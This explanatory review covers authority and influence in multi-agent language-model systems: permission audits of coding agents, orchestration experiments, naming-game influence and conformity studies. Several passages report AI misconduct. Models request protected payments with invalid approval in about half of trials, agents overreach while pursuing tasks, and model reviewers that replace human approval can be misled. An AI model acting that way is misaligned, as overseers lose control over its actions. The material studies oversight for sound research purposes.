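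A related measure, the authority cut, counts only the people or agents who must sign an approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the size of the smallest group whose signatures an action's rules accept. If an expense claim needs signatures from two of three managers, the authority cut is two, so an attacker would have to compromise two managers to make a false claim look properly approved.

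The authority cut can be smaller than m(x) because an action may need someone to carry it out as well as someone to sign for it. In the checkout team, one reviewer's signature is enough to approve a release, so the authority cut is one. But only the orchestrator can submit the change, so a release needs two principals.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the separation held when a model ignored it. They gave language models requests for protected actions, such as payments, with invalid proof of approval. Nemotron asked for the action anyway in 52.1 per cent of trials, and Llama in 54.2 per cent. None of the actions went through, because the tool that carried them out checked the signatures itself. A rule that existed only in the models' instructions would have failed in about half the trials. But the tool could not check whether a properly signed claim was true, and a false claim got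 through when enough signers were compromised.

### Outcomes that need no person

None of the three measures distinguishes people from models. Codex Ask and Codex Auto have the same System Authority and Authority Separation, even though a person reviews requests in one and an agent reviews them in the other. The scores for individual principals show who the reviewer is, but not how much the agents can do together.

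An audit could also report the share of possible outcomes that need no person. An outcome counts if at least one of its minimal sufficient coalitions contains only agents. Chen and colleagues do not publish this share, but it can be calculated from their counts. In Codex Ask, the 318 outcomes that need one principal are those the Assistant can produce alone, and the other 279 need the user. In Codex Auto, those 279 need the Guardian instead of the user, so no outcome needs a person.

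| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that need no person | Share (calculated from the published counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 53% |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 597 | 100% |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 100% |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 100% |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 14% |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 31% |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 99% |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 91% |

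The Gemini figures are the same with and without Model Review, because a model's approval does not change whether the user is needed. If the reviewing model referred a request to the user, a person would take part in that decision.

High separation can therefore occur with almost no human involvement. Gemini's Yolo mode with Model Review has an Authority Separation of 1.993, higher than the 1.857 of Default mode without Model Review. But the Yolo configuration requires a person for only seven outcomes, compared with 473 for the Default configuration. Using Authority Separation to measure human oversight would rank the two in the wrong order.

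The share should also be reported with the number of possible outcomes. Gemini's Plan mode has a share of 91 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Default, but it can produce fewer outcomes without a person (69, compared with 79). Plan's share is higher because it removes most of the outcomes for which Default would need the user.

For the checkout team, the share is 100 per cent if the list contains only the release, because the orchestrator and the model reviewer are together sufficient to approve it. Before the company added the model reviewer, every release needed the engineer, so the share was 0. Authority Separation was 2 in both cases.

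### Limits of the audit

AuthorityLens identifies which outcomes are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. In Codex Auto, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes need a review, but reviews are much rarer in actual use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

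The share of outcomes that need a person also does not measure how much of the work a person sees. In Codex Ask, a team could spend nearly all its time on the 318 outcomes that the Assistant can produce alone, or it could repeatedly work on the 279 that need approval.

Every outcome on the list has equal weight, so sorting the lines of a file counts as much as deploying software. Outcomes involving files make up nearly a quarter of the list. Chen and colleagues treat equal weighting as a convention for comparing systems and allow analysts to choose other weights. Suppose the checkout company lists nine kinds of draft that the orchestrator can write alone and one release that needs two principals. Authority Separation is 1.1 with equal weights and 1.5 if the release gets half of the total weight. Both figures are less useful to the company than knowing that the release needs two principals.

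The results also apply only to particular versions and settings. Chen and colleagues examined source code from August 2026, and defaults can change quickly. In one edition of OpenCode's documentation, Build can work outside the project folder by default, while in another it needs approval. *Harness Engineering* describes a second OpenCode permission system that reverses the existing default by forbidding actions unless a rule allows them, so an audit of that system could give very different results.

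Users also change settings. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had given standing permission for every command beginning with the word "python". AuthorityLens would treat this permission as a starting condition, so it would no longer count those users as taking part in outcomes that such commands can produce. The 53 per cent figure for Codex Ask therefore applies to the audited settings and may be too low for many people's own computers.

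Counting every reviewer as a separate principal is especially questionable in Codex Auto. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job". Trębacz and colleagues argue that the separation still helps, because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task while the reviewer only has to judge the request. In their tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of the actions in which an agent had gone too far in pursuing its task. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

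The result can depend on how an analyst counts reviewers that are not independent. If the Assistant and the Guardian were counted as one principal, Authority Separation in Codex Auto would fall from 1.467 to 1, the same as in Full Access. Treating them as identical would go too far, since the Guardian does refuse some requests. But an average of 1.467 principals does not mean an average of 1.467 independent judgments per outcome. Zhu and colleagues explicitly state the corresponding assumption for the authority cut, which holds only if different parties control the signers' credentials.

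Finally, the auditors may have missed a route. They can show that an outcome is possible by producing it, but they have to rule out every alternative to show that it is impossible or needs a reviewer. An overlooked route could mean that more outcomes are possible, or that a smaller coalition can produce them. The measured System Authority is therefore a lower bound, and the measured number of principals needed for each outcome is an upper bound. The measured Principal Authority could be too high or too low. If an auditor of the checkout team had overlooked a password that the orchestrator could always read, the orchestrator's true score would be 1 instead of the measured 1/2, and both reviewers' true scores would be 0.

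## Experiments on how agents divide up work

An audit shows which agents can bring about a result, but not how well a team works when a particular agent directs it. Researchers study that question with controlled experiments, in which they give the same tasks to teams with different arrangements and compare the results. Directing a team involves four separate decisions:

- how to split the task into parts
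- who gets each part
- whether a finished part is acceptable
- when to stop

In the checkout team, the orchestrator makes all four decisions while it prepares a change. It decides which piece of code the coding program should write, judges what comes back, and stops when it submits the change for review. The company could, for example, have a testing program accept or reject the code instead. The orchestrator would still assign work but could no longer let bad code through. An experiment that moves several of these decisions at once cannot show which of them affected the results.

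### Directing every action or only planning

In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tested assignment alone. They gave a language model a table of each agent's cost for each task and asked it to match agents to tasks at the lowest total cost. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to find the correct answers. Larger models generally did better but cost more to run. Some answers were invalid, for example because the model gave one agent two tasks or made up a lower cost than the table showed.

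Their second experiment used CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen in which up to six cooks fetch ingredients, operate tools and serve dishes before the orders expire. It compared three methods:

- **Individual:** a separate model controls each cook and chooses its actions.
- **Orchestrator:** one model chooses every action of every cook.
- **Planner:** one model writes a general plan whenever an order arrives, expires or is complete, and a separate worker model for each cook then chooses that cook's actions.

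The orchestrator method has only one agent in the sense used here, because its cooks run no models of their own. The planner is more like the checkout team's orchestrator, since it directs other agents that still make choices.

The table gives results for six cooks.

| Method | Directing model | Worker model | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | None | Llama 70B | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
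| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | None | 40 | $15.8 | 2.5 |
| Planner | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 42 | $15.0 | 2.8 |
| Orchestrator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |
| Planner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |

With Claude in charge, the orchestrator completed the most orders, but the planner completed more per dollar. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that cooks were idle less often with a GPT-4o planner than with a GPT-4o orchestrator.

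The planner method was cheaper partly because a cheaper model made most of the choices, not only because workers had more freedom. Claude cost $15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and Llama cost $2.80. A fairer comparison keeps the Llama workers and changes only the plan. Six Llama workers completed 40 orders with no plan, 42 with a plan from GPT-4o and 77 with a plan from Claude. GPT-4o and Claude had the same authority as planners, so the difference between 42 and 77 must come from how well they used it.

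A third experiment varied the information given to the planner. Claude planned for teams of one to three workers, drawn from three models of unequal ability. In one condition it had to discover their strengths during the game, and in the other it received each model's rate of successful actions. It had the same power to assign work in both conditions. Teams completed more orders per dollar when the planner received the success rates, especially if they included weak workers.

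In all the kitchen experiments, the models made only the first two decisions, and the game determined whether a dish counted and when the run ended. Under the planner method, the models shared their two decisions, with the planner setting the outline and the workers choosing each step.

### Five structures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team: independent, centrally directed, peer and mixed. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one of these five arrangements and one benchmark. They tested nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two, which gives 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest was GPT-5.

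The structures differ in who makes the four decisions. Independent agents work alone, and nobody checks their answers. Under central direction, an orchestrator splits the task among three workers, monitors their progress, and checks their output before combining it. This process runs for at most five rounds. Three peers instead make these decisions together in three rounds of debate. The mixed structure uses central direction but also lets workers exchange some messages.

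The table shows a single agent's average success rate on four benchmarks and how much higher or lower each team's rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's rate. A figure of −50 per cent means the team succeeded half as often as the single agent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Central direction | Peers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
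| Workbench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, which involves research across many web pages, teams of peers did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent, centrally directed teams did almost the same, and independent agents did 35 per cent worse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7 per cent better than a single agent and centrally directed teams did 19.2 per cent worse. The average change over all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3 per cent.

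Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and Minecraft to how well each task can be divided. To answer a question about a merger, the orchestrator could send one worker to the news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations. A single agent needed three turns to craft a stone wall: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. The orchestrator gave one worker the recipe and another the inventory, though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third worker's job was necessary. Better assignment or checking would not have fixed this, because the task should not have been split.

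Kim and colleagues also paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on BrowseComp-Plus, trying each as the orchestrator with the other as the workers. Teams with the strong model as workers did better for all three companies, scoring 21 per cent against 19 for OpenAI, 42 against 37 for Anthropic and 23 against 18 for Google. These gaps are small for a benchmark of 100 questions, but they suggest that the agent with the most authority over the work need not be the one whose ability matters most to the result.

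### Turns and budgets

More elaborate structures took many more turns, meaning exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds.

| Structure | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central direction | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Mixed | 44.3 | 5.1 |

A turn may be an instruction, a piece of work or a check, so these numbers do not measure how many decisions each agent made. They may also cover only part of the study, because the success rates published with them (46.6 per cent for one agent and 46.3 per cent for central direction) match the averages for four of the six benchmarks, excluding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The averages over all six are 45.5 and 44.0 per cent.

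Kim and colleagues report giving every structure the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. However, their published figures for success per thousand tokens are 67.7 for one agent and 21.5 for a centrally directed team. Because the two had nearly the same success rate, these figures imply that the team used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the budget excluded messages between agents.

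Elsewhere Kim and colleagues say they matched single agents and teams on total iterations, but the published settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and three centrally directed workers up to 45 between them. If teams did have more iterations, their failure to beat one agent on most benchmarks is stronger evidence against them, and their success in finance is less convincing.

### What the error figures measure

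Independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues report such task-level ratios separately, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2-fold error amplification for independent agents relative to a single agent therefore cannot refer to failed tasks.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate from the tokens in the traces. Kim and colleagues define it as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent agents score highest on this measure, which is odd because they exchange no messages and, by the study's own classification of errors, had no coordination failures. Kim and colleagues attribute the agents' high score to mistakes that pass unchecked into the final answer. The low figure for central direction fits the idea that an orchestrator catches errors by checking results, but the orchestrator also split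 and assigned the work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its power to reject a result.

### How well the measurements predict success

Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method for relating an outcome to several measurements at once, to predict success rates. The regression uses the language model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, a single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as error amplification. To test it, they divided the configurations into five groups and predicted each group's success rates using a regression fitted to the other four.

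The resulting cross-validated R-squared was 0.373, meaning the model's squared error was a little over a third lower than that from guessing the average every time. A simpler model with only general ability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360. The other variables therefore added 0.013, far less than the variation between the five groups, which had a standard deviation of 0.170.

Error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success after allowing for the other measures (p = 0.658). One interaction term, which lets the effect of amplification depend on how well a single agent does, was significant. But each structure has a single amplification value for all benchmarks, so the regression has only five distinct values and can hardly distinguish amplification from anything else that differs between the structures.

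Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The regression supports it less clearly, because the term that expresses the threshold was no longer significant in a stricter test that allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. A term that remained significant shows only that configurations do better on tasks where one agent does well. Agents working as peers also outperformed a single agent in Workbench, where the single agent was well above the threshold.

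The model was better at predicting which structure would perform best, and was right for 87 per cent of the configurations left out of the fitting. It was less accurate for newer language models. For GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the mixed structure would be best, but central direction or peers performed best each time.

### When a good plan still fails

A researcher could also assess an orchestrator by comparing its plan with a correct one. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models as orchestrators of the same seven workers on 679 tasks. They built each task backwards from a known answer, which gave them a reference sequence of workers and a checkpoint to pass at each step.

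The orchestrator had authority over all four decisions, within a limit of 20 steps. In the mode its instructions call the planner, it split the task and assigned the parts. In the auditor mode, it judged each result and could accept it, ask for another attempt or mark it as failed. The same model filled both roles, so if it misunderstood the task, it could request the wrong work and also judge that work by the wrong standard.

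Zhu and colleagues measure structural similarity by finding the longest series of worker calls that appears in the same order in both the plan and the reference. The similarity score combines the share of the plan and the share of the reference that this series covers. In one task, the reference calls a vision agent, then a retrieval agent twice, then an agent that operates an app. A plan that omits one retrieval call matches three of the four reference steps and adds none, so its similarity is about 86 per cent. A task counts as successful only if every checkpoint is correct.

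| Orchestrator | Structural similarity | Steps correct | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.38% | 60.83% | 29.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.28% | 53.33% | 44.14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.12% | 42.89% | 29.69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.19% | 39.33% | 36.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51.35% | 31.78% | 30.62% |
| GPT-5 | 33.27% | 25.11% | 11.71% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 called mostly the same workers as the reference, in a similar order, but completed fewer than a third of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed slightly more, with plans far less similar to the reference. The similarity measure covers only which workers the orchestrator called and in what order, so an orchestrator would still get a perfect score if it gave the right worker the wrong instructions or built the next step on a wrong answer.

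Requiring success on every checkpoint is also a demanding standard. An orchestrator that independently got each of four steps right 75 per cent of the time would complete only 32 per cent of such tasks. Similarity scores are still somewhat informative, since GPT-5 and other models with very low scores also had low success rates. However, a plan that would have worked can score low because it is different.

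Zhu and colleagues tested one part of the acceptance decision separately by inserting faults such as network timeouts and comparing the orchestrator's response with a reference response. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 97.19 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 74.58. Obvious faults therefore explain little of Claude's low rate of full success. The test does not measure how often an orchestrator would reject a plausible wrong answer from a worker, which, unlike a timeout, has no obvious sign of failure.

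They also measured how widely orchestrators spread their assignments, using entropy, which is 0 if one worker is certain to get the next part and highest if all are equally likely:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that worker i comes next. Across the models tested, 67.7 per cent of first steps went to the same worker, but by the sixth step no worker received more than about 22 per cent. Zhu and colleagues interpret this wider spread as growing uncertainty in the orchestrator. Because the shares combine many tasks and models, the spread could also widen because different tasks need different workers later on.

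### Training a model to allocate work

The orchestrators in these experiments were general-purpose models following instructions. Other researchers train a model specifically to orchestrate, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the responses that earn higher rewards more likely.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct seven others, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction, the model that will carry it out, and which earlier answers that model will receive. In one example, the Conductor assigns one model to devise an algorithm and gives its answer to a second model, which writes the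 program.

The reward was 0 if software could not read the workflow, 0.5 if the workflow was readable but its final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was correct. Training used 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but rarely had one worker check another's work. By the end, it often used separate planning and checking steps, although it received no reward specifically for either.

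The Conductor and its workers averaged 77.27 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.78 per cent for GPT-5, the best single worker. On graduate-level science questions they scored 87.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single worker on that test. A small model can therefore direct much stronger ones and improve on their results, at least on questions whose answers a program can check.

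The basic Conductor decides how to split the question and which worker gets each part, but not whether a result is acceptable. It writes the whole workflow before any worker starts, and the last worker's output becomes the answer. If that worker ignores a correct earlier answer and gives a wrong one, the Conductor cannot intervene.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of the Conductor that can choose itself as a worker. It then receives the previous answer and either returns it or starts another workflow, up to a preset limit. This gives the Conductor the power to accept a result and to stop. Comparing the two versions would be a good way to measure what those powers add, if the comparison accounted for the extra computation.

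*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives its trained orchestrator such powers from the start. The orchestrator sets a milestone, splits the work, assigns each part to a worker and runs independent parts at the same time. After combining the results, it either sets another milestone or gives a final answer. This lets it change the division of work in response to what the workers find, which the basic Conductor cannot do.

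Their training method estimates the value of individual decisions. From a given point in a run, it tries several alternative milestones or plans and continues each to the end, so that the alternatives share the same history. Three rewards then score each decision, for correct final answers, for low cost compared with the alternatives, and for plans that the software can execute. The first depends on the number of continuations, n, and the number that succeed, k:

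reward = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) ÷ B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

B is the beta function. The reward is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one whose n continuations all failed. A decision with no successes gets 0.5. One success in two gives 0.80, and two in four gives about 0.92. The success rate is the same, but the larger sample is better evidence.

Liu and colleagues report that the orchestrator performed best on all seven benchmarks, beating the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. On a measure of efficiency that accounts for cost, it did 1.16 to 1.59 times as well. They also report that it could work with agents that were not part of its training.

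The method credits decisions more precisely than a team's overall score does, but it does not credit all four decisions separately. A plan includes both how the work is split and which agent gets each part, so trying a new plan changes both together. Training directly rewards milestones and plans, while the orchestrator learns when to stop only as a by-product.

### What performance reveals about authority

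The experiments distribute the four decisions in different ways.

| Team | Splitting the task | Assigning the parts | Accepting a result | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues, orchestrator method | The single model | The single model | The game | The game |
| Amayuelas and colleagues, planner method | Planner in outline, workers in detail | Planner in outline, workers in detail | The game | The game |
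| Kim and colleagues, independent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Each agent for its own work |
| Kim and colleagues, central direction | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, within five rounds |
| Kim and colleagues, peers | The peers together | The peers together | The peers together | A preset limit of three rounds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, within 20 steps |
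| Nielsen and colleagues, basic Conductor | Conductor | Conductor | Nobody, unless a worker has a checking step | Conductor, before work begins |
| Liu and colleagues | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, when it combines results | Orchestrator |

Kim and colleagues' independent and centrally directed teams differ in all four columns of the table. The success rate on Workbench was about 62 per cent with central direction and 56 per cent with independent agents, but the gain could have come from better division of the work, from checking or from more computation. A researcher who wanted to measure how much the power to reject work contributes would have to remove only that power and keep the same orchestrator, plan and budget. Agachan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this design than any comparison in the table. It had one Manager that could require revisions and another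 that could only comment.

Even then, a success rate would measure how much a power helps the team, not how often an agent uses it. Suppose two orchestrators both score 60 per cent. One accepts everything its workers produce, while the other sends back a third of it but often rejects good work. The second exercises far more authority, despite the equal scores. An experiment could detect this difference by also recording how often the orchestrator rejected a result, how often a worker departed from its assignment, and who ended the run.

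None of these measurements would show what the team is allowed to do without human approval. No human approver took part in any of the experiments, and a benchmark's program scored the final result. The checkout team's scores, like a time horizon, would stay the same if the retailer abolished its review rule.

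## Experiments on influence and coordination among agents

Success rates measure how well a team works but not which member the others follow. Suppose the retailer replaces the model reviewer with a panel of three models that decide by majority vote. The three models have equal voting power, because a power index depends only on the voting rule. But if they discuss a change before voting, and two of them nearly always adopt the third one's view, the third determines most of the panel's decisions. It has the same authority as the others but more influence, meaning that its view changes what they choose.

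Three approvals look the same in a vote count whether the models agreed independently or two of them followed the third. To study influence, researchers therefore set up groups whose members start with different views or information and observe which view the group adopts.

### The naming game

In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), Minegishi, Feng and colleagues asked which model a mixed group follows when no answer is better than another. They used a naming game, in which agents repeatedly name the same object. The main version has 24 agents and three meaningless five-letter labels, such as "fmhja":

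1. Eight agents run each of three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.
2. Each agent has a memory of the last 20 labels it heard. At the start, the researchers fill it with 20 copies of the label assigned to that agent's model, so the three models disagree completely.
3. A program picks one agent at random to speak and another to listen.
4. The speaker receives its memory and the three permitted labels, in random order, and outputs one label.
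5. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one. The speaker's memory stays the same.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 up to 1,440 times, which is usually enough for the whole population to agree.

The prompt does not ask the agents to agree, offer a reward or reveal which model gave each label. Every agent is equally likely to speak, and a vote at the start would be a three-way tie. In earlier work by Tanaka, every agent ran the same model, and chance determined which label won.

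Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. They rotated the labels among the models so that no model could win just because its label was an attractive string. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, the middle model's came second and the weakest model's came last. The strongest model was the one with the highest benchmark scores, and it was also the largest in the three families that publish model sizes. For Gemma 4, the largest model's label won 78 per cent of trials, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

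The stronger model also won most trials with two labels and 12 agents on each side. Each pair had 48 of these trials, which used a memory of only six labels.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Share of trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.83 |

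The share expected by chance is 0.5. With a memory of 20 labels, the larger Gemma model's share rose to 0.90, while GPT-5's was 0.62. Stronger models therefore tend to lead, but the size of their advantage depends on the model family and the agents' memory length.

The advantage nearly disappeared when Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39 per cent of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25 per cent, where chance is 33 per cent. The researchers conclude that a model leads mainly when there is a large gap in size or capability. Size seems to matter more, because Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B won almost equally often even though the researchers report scores of 85.2 and 69.0 per cent for them on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A company therefore could not safely use benchmark scores to predict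 which of two vendors' models would lead a team.

### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the results by how strongly each model favours the most common label in its memory. They call this its assertion strength, w. If a label fills a share mₖ of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability:

xₖ = mₖ × [1 + w × (mₖ − Σ mₗ²)]

The sum adds the squares of all the labels' shares. When w is 0, the agent outputs each label in proportion to its share of the memory. When w is positive, it outputs the most common label more often than that label's share. If one of two labels fills 60 per cent of the memory, the sum is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, which is 0.08 below that label's share. An agent with a w of 2.52 then outputs the more common label with probability 0.6 × (1 + 2.52 × 0.08), or about 72 per cent. With a w of 3.44, the probability is about 77 per cent.

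Those are the fitted values for the smallest and largest Gemma models; the value for the middle model is 3.19. Minegishi and colleagues estimated them by comparing every label an agent produced with its memory at that moment, allowing separately for a tendency to repeat the last label received. Assertion strength also rose with model size in both Qwen families.

For the whole population, they propose that a label's share, x̄ₖ, changes at the rate:

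x̄ₖ × (wₖ x̄ₖ − Σ wₗ x̄ₗ²)

Here wₖ is the assertion strength of the model that started with label k, and one unit of time is roughly the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. Each label starts with a share of one third, so the initial rate simplifies to (wₖ − average w)/9. The Gemma average is 3.05. The largest model's label therefore initially gains about 4 percentage points per unit of time, the middle model's gains between 1 and 2, and the smallest model's loses about 6.

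The larger model is influential because it responds consistently to its memory. Other agents' labels enter its memory as they do everyone else's, but it keeps saying its original label for as long as that label is the most common one there. Smaller models follow their memories less closely and drift from their original labels sooner. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at picking up patterns from a prompt, but they did not test this.

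Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their explanation. They estimated the strengths from the same trials the strengths are supposed to explain, so the good fit shows that the explanation is consistent with those trials but does not test a prediction. Their method could not separate the large model from the medium one in the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The population formula also gives each label the strength of the model that introduced it, even after other models have begun to say it. When they instead let each agent's strength support whatever label it was currently saying, the theory described the smallest models' occasional wins better but no longer predicted which label would win. The evidence that larger models usually win is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

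### What the naming game leaves out

Agents do settle some matters that resemble the game, such as what to name a variable or how to format a file. If the checkout orchestrator and the coding program use different date formats, either format will work as long as both use it. The game's results suggest that the larger model's usual format may prevail without anyone choosing it.

Most decisions about a checkout page have better and worse answers, and an agent can defend its answer with a test result. The game does not test whether a large model would still lead when a small one had the evidence. Minegishi and colleagues cite a study by El and colleagues in which the agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. They also cite work in which a single persuasive adversary steered a group's debate. An agent that can say only "fmhja" cannot persuade the others, so the game does not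 measure influence through persuasion.

The game also has no roles. All pairs of agents are equally likely to interact, whereas workers under central direction receive messages only from the orchestrator. A small model acting as orchestrator could shape everything the larger workers read. If a small model had to approve every release, it could block a change that all the larger ones supported, even if its labels rarely spread.

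### Majority pressure

Researchers can measure how often an agent abandons a correct answer because others disagree. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, including school science, logical deduction and a text version of Solomon Asch's line-judgment task. Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people often accept an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room gives it.

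Soffer and colleagues had each model answer a question alone, then showed it the same question with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to that answer in 13.3 per cent of trials, and in 6.7 per cent when asked to reason before answering.

Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it and its peers belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, two model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green". Averaged over these three divisions, models followed a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7 per cent of trials and a wrong majority from the other group in 7.6 per cent. Even the meaningless colours had an effect, with rates of 16.4 and 4.2 per cent. The same pattern was much stronger among people in a 1990 experiment that the paper cites. Their conformity was 32 per cent without groups, 58 per cent with a majority from their own group and 8 per cent with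 a majority from the other group.

Adding one peer that gave the correct answer did not reliably help. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer without reasoning first.

| Wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's own group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

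In Asch's experiments, one ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. But a language model facing a majority from its own group conformed more often when it had an ally from the other group. If the retailer bought a single reviewer from a second vendor to challenge a panel of similar models, the panel might become more likely to repeat its mistake. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects, so this is less of a concern for reviewers that reason before answering.

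These results partly agree with the naming game. In both experiments, an agent's answer depends on what most others have said, even though nobody has given them authority over it. But here the models kept their own answers in most trials, so a majority has much less influence when a model can work out the answer for itself. Model size may also have a different effect. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small by current standards, yielded most often, at 40.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. In the naming game, larger models follow the majority in their memory most closely. A tendency to repeat the common answer when no answer is correct may therefore be a poor predictor of which models give up correct answers.

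Soffer and colleagues supplied the seven answers themselves, so the experiment measures how easily a model yields, not which member it would follow in a real discussion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) studies groups that do hold discussions, and separates cases in which an agent adopts a majority answer better than its own from cases in which the majority's answer is worse. In groups of language models, a single switch to a better answer could accompany a change from a loss to a gain in the group's result, and a single switch to a worse one could accompany the reverse. Even low rates of conformity can therefore matter to a group's decision.

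An agent that yields may also not have changed its view completely. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activations of four models under a unanimous majority and finds that agents that give in still represent the premise behind their original answer. A unanimous vote could therefore hide a disagreement that the messages do not show either.

### Information that only one member holds

A group can also choose wrongly without any pressure if each member doesn't share a vital fact. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the hidden profile method from social psychology. All members receive some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and these favour the right option once the group combines them. No member knows that the others have different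 information.

In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town reached through a tunnel or a city reached over a bridge. The shared facts make the hill look worst, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails and its school lacks privacy. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The group must combine these facts to see that both the bridge and the tunnel are unsafe.

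Li and colleagues tried three such tasks on people and on GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

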